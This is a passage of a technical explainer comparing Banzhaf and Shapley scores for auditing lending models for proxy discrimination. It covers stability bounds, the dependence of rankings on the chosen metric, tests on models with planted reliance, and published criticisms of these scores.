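| Shapley | √(2/*n*) | 0.45 |
| Leave-one-out | √(*n* + 1) | 3.32 |

Banzhaf has the lowest figure of any semivalue and leave-one-out has the highest. Lin and colleagues also consider methods with efficiency, which means that the scores add up to the total change. Banzhaf lacks this property. Among efficient methods whose scores always lie between a feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions, Shapley has the lowest figure, and the highest is about 2. If an auditor has to account for the whole gap between an applicant and the average, no method in this class is more stable than Shapley.

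The second measure is the largest error in any one coalition value, and by this measure Banzhaf, Shapley and leave-one-out tie. If every coalition value is wrong by at most 0.01, every marginal contribution is wrong by at most 0.02, and so is any weighted average of marginal contributions. This measure suits systematic errors. For example, if the auditor's sample contains too many rich applicants, the errors may all push a feature's score in the same direction, and averaging over more coalitions will not remove them.

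Comparing absolute changes in scores also favours a method that produces small scores. Wang and Jia note this problem and therefore prefer to compare rankings. Suppose a model has ten features, any one of which is enough to add 0.50 to the output. Each Banzhaf score is about 0.001 and each Shapley score is 0.05. A total error of 0.01 can move the Banzhaf scores by 20% of their combined size, but the Shapley scores by only 3%.

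### Changes to the model or the applicant

When a lender updates its model, an auditor may want to know whether last year's scores still hold. Lin and colleagues prove that the list of scores changes by at most 2√*n* times the largest difference between the old and new models' outputs, where *n* is the number of features. With 20 features and outputs that never differ by more than 0.01, the limit is 0.09. The limit is the same for Banzhaf, Shapley and leave-one-out scores, so it is not a reason to prefer one of them.

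The replacement rule matters more because it determines the inputs on which differences between the models affect the scores. Conditional draws produce only realistic inputs, but with a fixed baseline or marginal draws, the auditor has to consider the largest difference on any conceivable input. Suppose the old and new models' approval probabilities differ by at most 0.01 for realistic applicants but could differ by as much as 1 for unrealistic ones. If 30% of the filled-in inputs for a coalition are unrealistic, its value could change by as much as 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.307. Banzhaf's weights may make this problem worse because they favour middle-sized coalitions, whose filled-in inputs are the least realistic.

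Conditional draws avoid this, but their stability can hide which input a model uses. Lin and colleagues built two models with four inputs, the first two of which were always identical in the data. One model gave the first input a coefficient of 5 and the second a coefficient of 0, and the other model swapped them, so both made the same prediction for every realistic case. Conditional draws gave the two models nearly identical scores, while baseline and marginal scores could differ widely. If the first input were race and the second a perfect proxy, conditional draws could not show which of the two the model used.

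The order of the replacement rules reverses for small changes to the applicant rather than the model. Conditional draws are less stable here because a slightly different income can change which people supply the absent values. The limits are again the same for Banzhaf and Shapley. These limits also assume that the model's output changes gradually with its inputs, which is not true of a yes-or-no decision or a decision tree, where a tiny change can cross a threshold.

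The model's smoothness can matter as much as the auditor's choice of score. Lin and colleagues trained networks to predict the quality of white wines from 11 measurements, using different amounts of weight decay, a training penalty that discourages large weights. Stronger penalties made the Shapley scores more stable under small changes to the inputs, and the Banzhaf scores followed a similar pattern.

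Scores are too stable if they barely change when the model does. To test for this, the researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the scores before and after. By the end, the correlation had fallen to nearly zero for the methods that remove features, including Banzhaf and Shapley. It was still about 0.5 for two popular methods based on the slope of the model's output, so their scores partly reflected something other than what the network had learned.

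### Changing the quantity of interest

An auditor may also worry that the ranking depends on the quantity being explained. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) study the equivalent problem for training examples, whose value can depend on whether the analyst judges a model by accuracy, F1 score or another measure. They scored 100 examples from each of eight datasets and compared the rankings by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. All the methods used the same sampled orderings, so differences between estimators cannot explain these results, though they might explain the CIFAR10 results.

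| Dataset | Accuracy and F1: Shapley | Accuracy and F1: Banzhaf | Accuracy and log-loss: Shapley | Accuracy and log-loss: Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

Switching from accuracy to F1 changed the Banzhaf ranking less than the Shapley ranking on all eight datasets except Pol. On the Credit data, the Shapley ranking partly reversed. Switching from accuracy to log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, gave results much less favourable to Banzhaf. The Shapley rankings under these two metrics agreed clearly better than the Banzhaf rankings on four datasets, and the Banzhaf ranking partly reversed on the CPU data.

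Tamine and colleagues explain the first result by looking at each coalition size separately. Two measures produce similar rankings if they agree on the players' marginal contributions at the sizes that carry the most weight. On the Titanic data, two basic quantities underlying accuracy and F1 agreed most at middle sizes, which carry nearly all the weight in Banzhaf scores. On a breast cancer dataset, they agreed at every size, and the choice of index made little difference.

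Two audit measures do not necessarily agree more on middle-sized coalitions of features than on others. An auditor who is unsure whether to explain the difference between two groups' approval rates or their ratio can compute both rankings and see whether they differ. The second ranking takes almost no extra computation because it uses the same model runs.

### Other weights for other kinds of noise

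Banzhaf's safety margin is the best available if the auditor knows nothing about the errors. Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, ask what happens if some coalitions are noisier than others. They consider weighted Banzhaf values, in which each player joins with a fixed probability *p*, and a simple model of the noise. Each player has two random factors, one for when the player is in the coalition and one for when the player is out, and the noise in a coalition's value is the product of the factors that apply. The best choice is then

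*p* = (*a* − *c*) / (*a* + *b* − 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of the factor for being out, *b* is the variance of the factor for being in, and *c* is their covariance. "Best" means that it minimises the greatest possible uncertainty about the scores. Li and Yu prove that, with more than three players, no other semivalue does as well, so Shapley is never the most robust choice under this kind of noise. Ordinary Banzhaf is best only when the two variances are equal.

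The best *p* often stays close to one half. If *b* is 1.2 times *a* and the covariance is zero, the noise variance is about six times as large for a full coalition of ten players as for the empty coalition, but the best *p* is 0.45. In Li and Yu's experiments with real training noise, the most consistent ranking often came from a weighted Banzhaf value, but which one varied with the dataset. They conclude that no single value is best everywhere, either for consistency or for finding mislabelled examples.

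For an auditor who uses marginal draws, the formula usually gives a best *p* above one half. Larger coalitions keep more of the applicant's features and leave fewer values to fill in at random, so they usually have less sampling error. If each kept feature reduced the variance by a fifth, the best *p* would be 0.56. But changing *p* also changes what the score measures. In the five-flag example, each flag's score is 0.50 × (1 − *p*)⁴. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.56 lowers that score from 0.031 to about 0.02, which makes the proxies even harder to find.

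A *p* of 0.2 would raise each flag's score to 0.20, four times the score of the missed payment. If the model required all five flags, each flag would score less than 0.001 at the same *p*. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of rule the model has learned should therefore compute the scores at several low and high values of *p*, though some of them will need more queries to reach the same precision.

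## Testing the audit on models whose behaviour is known

A score can be stable and still be wrong, and an auditor cannot detect this from a lender's model alone. If race scores zero, either the model ignores race or the method has missed the model's reliance on it. The auditor can first test the method on models deliberately built to rely on race or a proxy. Because the correct answer is already known for these models, the auditor can count each index's misses and false alarms.

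### Planting reliance

The surest way to plant reliance is to write the rule by hand, as in the five-flag model. The alternative is to add a proxy to the training data and train a model in the usual way. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a recipe for this, in which the new feature is the protected attribute plus random noise. If the two groups are equally large and coded 0 and 1, a correlation of *r* requires normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of

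σ = ½ √(1/*r*² − 1)

The standard deviation of the noise is 1.94 for a correlation of 0.25, 0.87 for 0.5 and 0.44 for 0.75. With no noise, the feature is a copy of the protected attribute. The paper tested measures of bias in data, for which the presence of a proxy is enough. But a trained model may not use the new feature, so an auditor who uses this method should check that changing the feature alone changes the model's output.

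A basic set of tests covers direct use, one proxy, several redundant proxies, and opposite effects in two subgroups, plus a control model with no planted reliance. The table shows the exact scores for hand-written versions. Each model adds 0.05 to the risk score for a missed payment and 0.50 for whatever the auditor has planted. Each characteristic is present in half of the applicants. The redundant flags always occur together, and the other features the model uses are independent. The scores use marginal draws, with all the absent values taken from one random person. Each score in the table is the average absolute value over all applicants. The missed payment scores 0.025 under both indices, and the auditor raises an alarm for any protected or proxy feature that scores higher.

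| What the auditor plants | Feature scored | Banzhaf | Shapley | Missed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Race | 0 | 0 | (control) |
| Direct use of race | Race | 0.25 | 0.25 | neither |
| One proxy flag | The flag | 0.25 | 0.25 | neither |
| Five flags, any one enough | Each flag | 0.016 | 0.05 | Banzhaf |
| Eleven flags, any one enough | Each flag | 0.0002 | 0.023 | both |
| Exactly one of woman and part-time | Sex | 0.125 | 0.125 | neither |

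If the auditor averaged signed scores instead, both indices would miss the last model because its opposite effects cancel. Scoring all the flags as one group gives 0.25 regardless of the number of flags, so the test should include both group and individual scores.

The number of misses depends on the alarm limit. With a limit of 0.01 instead of 0.025, the Banzhaf method would catch the five flags. Banzhaf scores tend to be smaller for redundant proxies, so a shared limit can make the Banzhaf index look worse than it is. It is fairer to compare misses after setting each index's limit so that both raise the same share of false alarms on the control models.

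The auditor should repeat each test with different effect sizes, correlations and numbers of features, using the same estimator and number of queries as in the real audit. It takes many trials to show that misses are rare. If an index misses nothing in 100 independent trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss. It also helps if a colleague plants the reliance without telling the auditor which models are controls.

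*Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (2025) shows how to report such results, although its method does not use power indices. One of its synthetic models is biased against women and another against Black women only. For the model biased against women, the method's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 across settings, and its recall (the share of planted cases it found) ranged from 0.87 to 0.90.

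### Controls for false alarms

A good control keeps the link between a feature and the protected group but removes the model's reliance on that feature. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* does this with synthetic data, raising the correlation between an input and the protected attribute from 0 to 1. In one version the model learns to discriminate, and in the other the outcome is unrelated to that input. An auditor testing for reliance should see scores rise only in the first version. If they also rise in the second, the method is detecting that correlation rather than the model's behaviour.

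*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) similarly requires a score of exactly zero for a decision that uses no protected proxy. It warns that comparing applicants with the average applicant can give such a decision a nonzero score, and compares them with the favoured group instead. But the choice of comparison cannot cause this false alarm when the auditor queries the model itself, because replacing an input that the model ignores does not change its output. The false alarm can arise when the auditor uses an approximation, such as the linear model that the paper fits to the hiring system's scores, because the approximation may give weight to an input that the system ignores. The control models should therefore go through every step of the audit, including any approximation.

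### The planted-postcode test

Datta, Sen and Zick ran an early test of this kind on the adult census data. They gave each person a random postcode and made a fraction *f* of the postcodes discriminatory, so that anyone in the protected group with one of those postcodes was automatically refused. As *f* increased, the measured influence of sex on decisions rose almost linearly, while the influence of marital status fell. They repeated the test on the arrest data, using race instead of sex.

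The straight line follows from the design. Postcodes are random, so the influence of sex is a weighted average:

influence of sex = (1 − *f*) × (influence in ordinary postcodes) + *f* × (influence in discriminatory postcodes)

Marital status loses influence because it cannot change a decision the planted rule has already fixed. The test is a useful check on the method and the code because it confirms that the measure changes in proportion to the amount of discrimination.

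The test did not check whether the measure can find a proxy. Random postcodes carry no information about sex, so the planted rule has to use sex directly, and the postcode only determines where it does so. The test also did not compare Banzhaf with Shapley, because the researchers replaced one input at a time, but both indices would probably have passed. The planted rule approves anyone whom the original classifier approves and who is either a man or living in an ordinary postcode. If these three conditions are treated as yes-or-no features, the rule is the same as the lender's original rule, and sex has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/6.

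### Exact scores for a network with 22 inputs

Kulynych and Troncoso compared the Banzhaf index with other measures of importance because they had no planted answer to check it against. Their heart-scan network had one hidden layer of 20 neurons and classified 86% of the test scans correctly. Its 22 yes-or-no inputs have 4,194,304 possible combinations, few enough to compute the index exactly. The results were almost the same as the network's gradients averaged over the real scans. A gradient measures how steeply the network's output changes as an input changes.

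This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that either measure is right. As Kulynych and Troncoso point out, Banzhaf devised the index because weights and power can differ, and in a linear model the gradients are the weights. In Nassau County, gradients would have given the three powerless representatives scores of 3, 1 and 1, the number of votes each held. The paper doesn't report Shapley values, which the researchers could have calculated from the same 4,194,304 outputs.

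### How often the indices disagree on real models

The best evidence on real models still comes from Karczmarz and colleagues, who counted the swaps needed to turn the Banzhaf ranking into the Shapley ranking. Their full results cover the top three, ten and twenty features, for boosted models, which combine many trees, and for single trees with depth limits between 10 and 100.

| Data and model | Swaps in top 3 | Swaps in top 10 | Swaps in top 20 |
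|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, boosted | 0.02 | 1.05 | – |
| Health, boosted | 0.01 | 0.34 | 1.53 |
| Insurance, boosted | 0.02 | 0.73 | – |
| Flights, boosted | 0.23 | 3.08 | 8.63 |
| House prices, single tree | 0.08 | 1.73 | – |
| Health, single tree | 0.33 | 4.33 | 11.62 |
| Insurance, single tree | 1.10 | 6.79 | – |
| Flights, single tree | 0.84 | 6.39 | 14.11 |

For the boosted models, the two indices nearly always agreed on the three most important features. When the researchers averaged absolute scores over a whole dataset, the indices gave the same feature order for three of the four boosted models and differed only slightly for the flights model.

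For the single trees, the two rankings differ by 6.8 swaps, which is close to the average of 7.1 for two random orderings of the same ten features. But the number of swaps is a crude measure of disagreement. Moving one feature from tenth place to first and shifting the other nine down takes nine swaps, even though those nine stay in the same order. Exchanging a proxy in second place with the feature in tenth takes only one. An auditor should therefore look at how far each suspected proxy moves between the two rankings.

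Of the four datasets, the flights data are the closest to a lender's file with many postcodes. The researchers had split categories such as airline and airport into yes-or-no columns, which gave 647 columns. Among the boosted models, the one trained on these data also showed the most disagreement between the orderings. Karczmarz and colleagues note that the orderings differ more when a model uses many features, because the individual scores become smaller.

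### What the agreement theorem leaves out

The theorem by Karczmarz and colleagues that average absolute scores agree under both indices requires every combination of yes-or-no features to be equally common and the feature being scored to push the output only one way. The proof starts with one applicant *x* and one coalition *S*. Adding feature *i* changes the coalition value by

½ × average of [*f*(*y*) − *f*(*y* with *i* flipped)]

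over all inputs *y* that match *x* on *i* and on the features in *S*. If feature *i* pushes only one way, all these differences have the same sign, so nothing cancels. Averaging over all applicants then counts every input *y* equally often, whichever coalition the auditor started with. Every coalition therefore gives the same average, half the typical size of the change from flipping *i*, and the weights on the coalitions make no difference.

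Redundant proxies usually violate the condition on the data, because people who have one tie to a district tend to have the others. When the five flags always occur together, as in the planted model, only Banzhaf's method misses them. If all 32 combinations of flags were equally common, the theorem would apply, and both indices would miss the flags, giving each a score of 0.016.

The condition about direction fails when a feature has opposing effects. Suppose a model approves applicants who have an odd number of three characteristics, one of which is being a woman. Changing an applicant's sex always reverses the decision, but neither score shows this. When all combinations are equally common, sex has an average absolute score of 0.125 by Banzhaf's method and 0.167 by Shapley's, compared with 0.5 in a model that approves all women. Shapley's score is higher because the effect appears only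 when the auditor keeps both of the other features, and Shapley's method gives that coalition more weight.

### When an irrelevant feature scores highest

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) presents the most direct criticism of these scores. It constructs a small classifier in which the feature with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant to the decision, meaning that its value belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision.

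Suppose a lender's model orders a fraud check if the applicant lives in a listed district and has exactly one of three warning signs. An applicant who lives in a listed district but has no warning signs gets no check. The absence of all three signs guarantees this result wherever the applicant lives, so the signs are relevant to this decision and the district is not.

Assume that all 16 combinations are equally common. Three of them lead to a check, so the chance of a check is 3/16 when the auditor keeps none of the applicant's values. The marginal contributions are:

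| Feature added | Other features kept | Change in the chance of a check |
|---|---|---|
| District | None | +3/16 |
| District | One or two signs (six coalitions) | +1/4 each |
| District | All three signs | 0 |
| One sign | None | +1/16 |
| One sign | District only | +1/8 |
| One sign | One other sign, with or without the district (four coalitions) | 0 |
| One sign | Both other signs | −1/4 |
| One sign | Both other signs and the district | −1/2 |

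Averaging these with each index's weights gives the scores below. Marques-Silva and Huang calculated only the Shapley values.

| Feature | Relevant to this decision? | Banzhaf value | Shapley value | Pivotality in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | No | 0.211 | 0.172 | 0.375 |
| Each warning sign | Yes | −0.070 | −0.120 | 0.375 |

The problem is worse under Banzhaf's method, which gives the district three times the score of each sign, compared with 1.4 times under Shapley's method. This is because a sign has its largest effect when the auditor keeps all the other features, and Banzhaf's method gives that coalition a weight of 1/8, compared with 1/4 under Shapley's.

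Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no classifier with four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7% of these 65,534 classifiers, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one decision. That figure exaggerates how common the problem is, because each classifier makes 16 decisions and only 10% of all decisions are affected. An irrelevant feature outranks all the others in 0.16% of decisions, and 1.9% of classifiers have at least one such decision. Most of these classifiers are arbitrary rules unlike anything a lender would use, so the rates for trained models could be quite different.

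An earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), also reports that in its tests the SHAP software's results essentially never matched the exact Shapley values. This gives auditors another reason to try the software on small rules whose scores they can work out by hand.

### Replies to the criticism

The district's score is positive because living there makes a check more likely, while the warning signs have negative scores because their absence makes one less likely. One could argue that this difference between positive and negative scores resolves the difficulty. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this argument because the district plays no part in producing this applicant's result or in changing it. They are right about this decision, but the district's Shapley value averages how much keeping the district changes the chance of a check. In one such change, the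 chance doubles from 3/16 to 3/8.

In a proxy audit, the high score correctly shows that the model uses the district. Another applicant with exactly one warning sign would get a check only if they lived there. Across the whole model, the district is pivotal as often as each of the signs. The score would be misleading only if the lender gave it to this applicant as the main reason for the decision.

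Another reply keeps the two indices but changes the game. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, start by listing the smallest sets of features that could change the decision if their values changed. A coalition earns credit for each of these sets in which it holds at least one feature fixed, because the set can then no longer change the decision. A set of *k* features gives each member a share of 1/*k* under Shapley's method and 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ under Banzhaf's. Irrelevant features always score zero and relevant ones always score above zero. In the fraud example, each warning sign could change the decision alone, so each scores 1/3 under both indices and the district scores zero.

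That zero is correct for the applicant but would be a miss in an audit of the model, so an auditor would have to score many applicants, including some with only one warning sign. Redundant proxies are still a problem. If any one of five flags is enough for a refusal, an applicant with all five can avoid refusal only by changing all five. Each flag then scores 1/5 by Shapley's method and 1/16 by Banzhaf's. The new scores can also be slow to compute, taking 493 seconds on average for a boosted model of vehicle types, compared with a thousandth of a second for SHAP.

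Amri-Jouidel and colleagues respond to the criticism by computing five different efficient values and taking a majority vote, so a feature counts as unfair if it is unfair under most of them. This protects against a quirk in one set of weights, but all five values are computed from the same coalition values, so the vote cannot correct a fault in the game those coalition values define.

There is also a limit to what changing the weights can achieve. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li and colleagues study how to find the set of features that most raises a prediction when kept and most lowers it when removed. They prove that, with more than three features, there are always two sets that no test based on Banzhaf, Shapley or any other linear score can compare more reliably than a coin toss in the worst case. The scores compress 2ⁿ coalition values into *n* numbers, so very different models can have identical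 scores. An auditor can still compare two specific groups of proxies by querying the model on them directly.

### The missing comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared Banzhaf and Shapley scores in a fairness audit. Huang and colleagues come closest. They computed Banzhaf and Shapley versions of their new score on the Adult dataset and on two datasets about reoffending, one of which includes race and gender. On that dataset, the two versions often ranked the top features in the same order, partly because the indices give identical shares when one or two features are enough to change a decision and differ only when three or more are needed. The researchers measured how similar the rankings were but did not test whether either version found a proxy.

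Amri-Jouidel and colleagues audited a gap between men and women, but without the Banzhaf value. In their August 2026 guide to power indices, Naudot and colleagues describe the choice of index for a given task as understudied. For now, an auditor who wants to know which index misses fewer proxies will have to test them on models with planted proxies.
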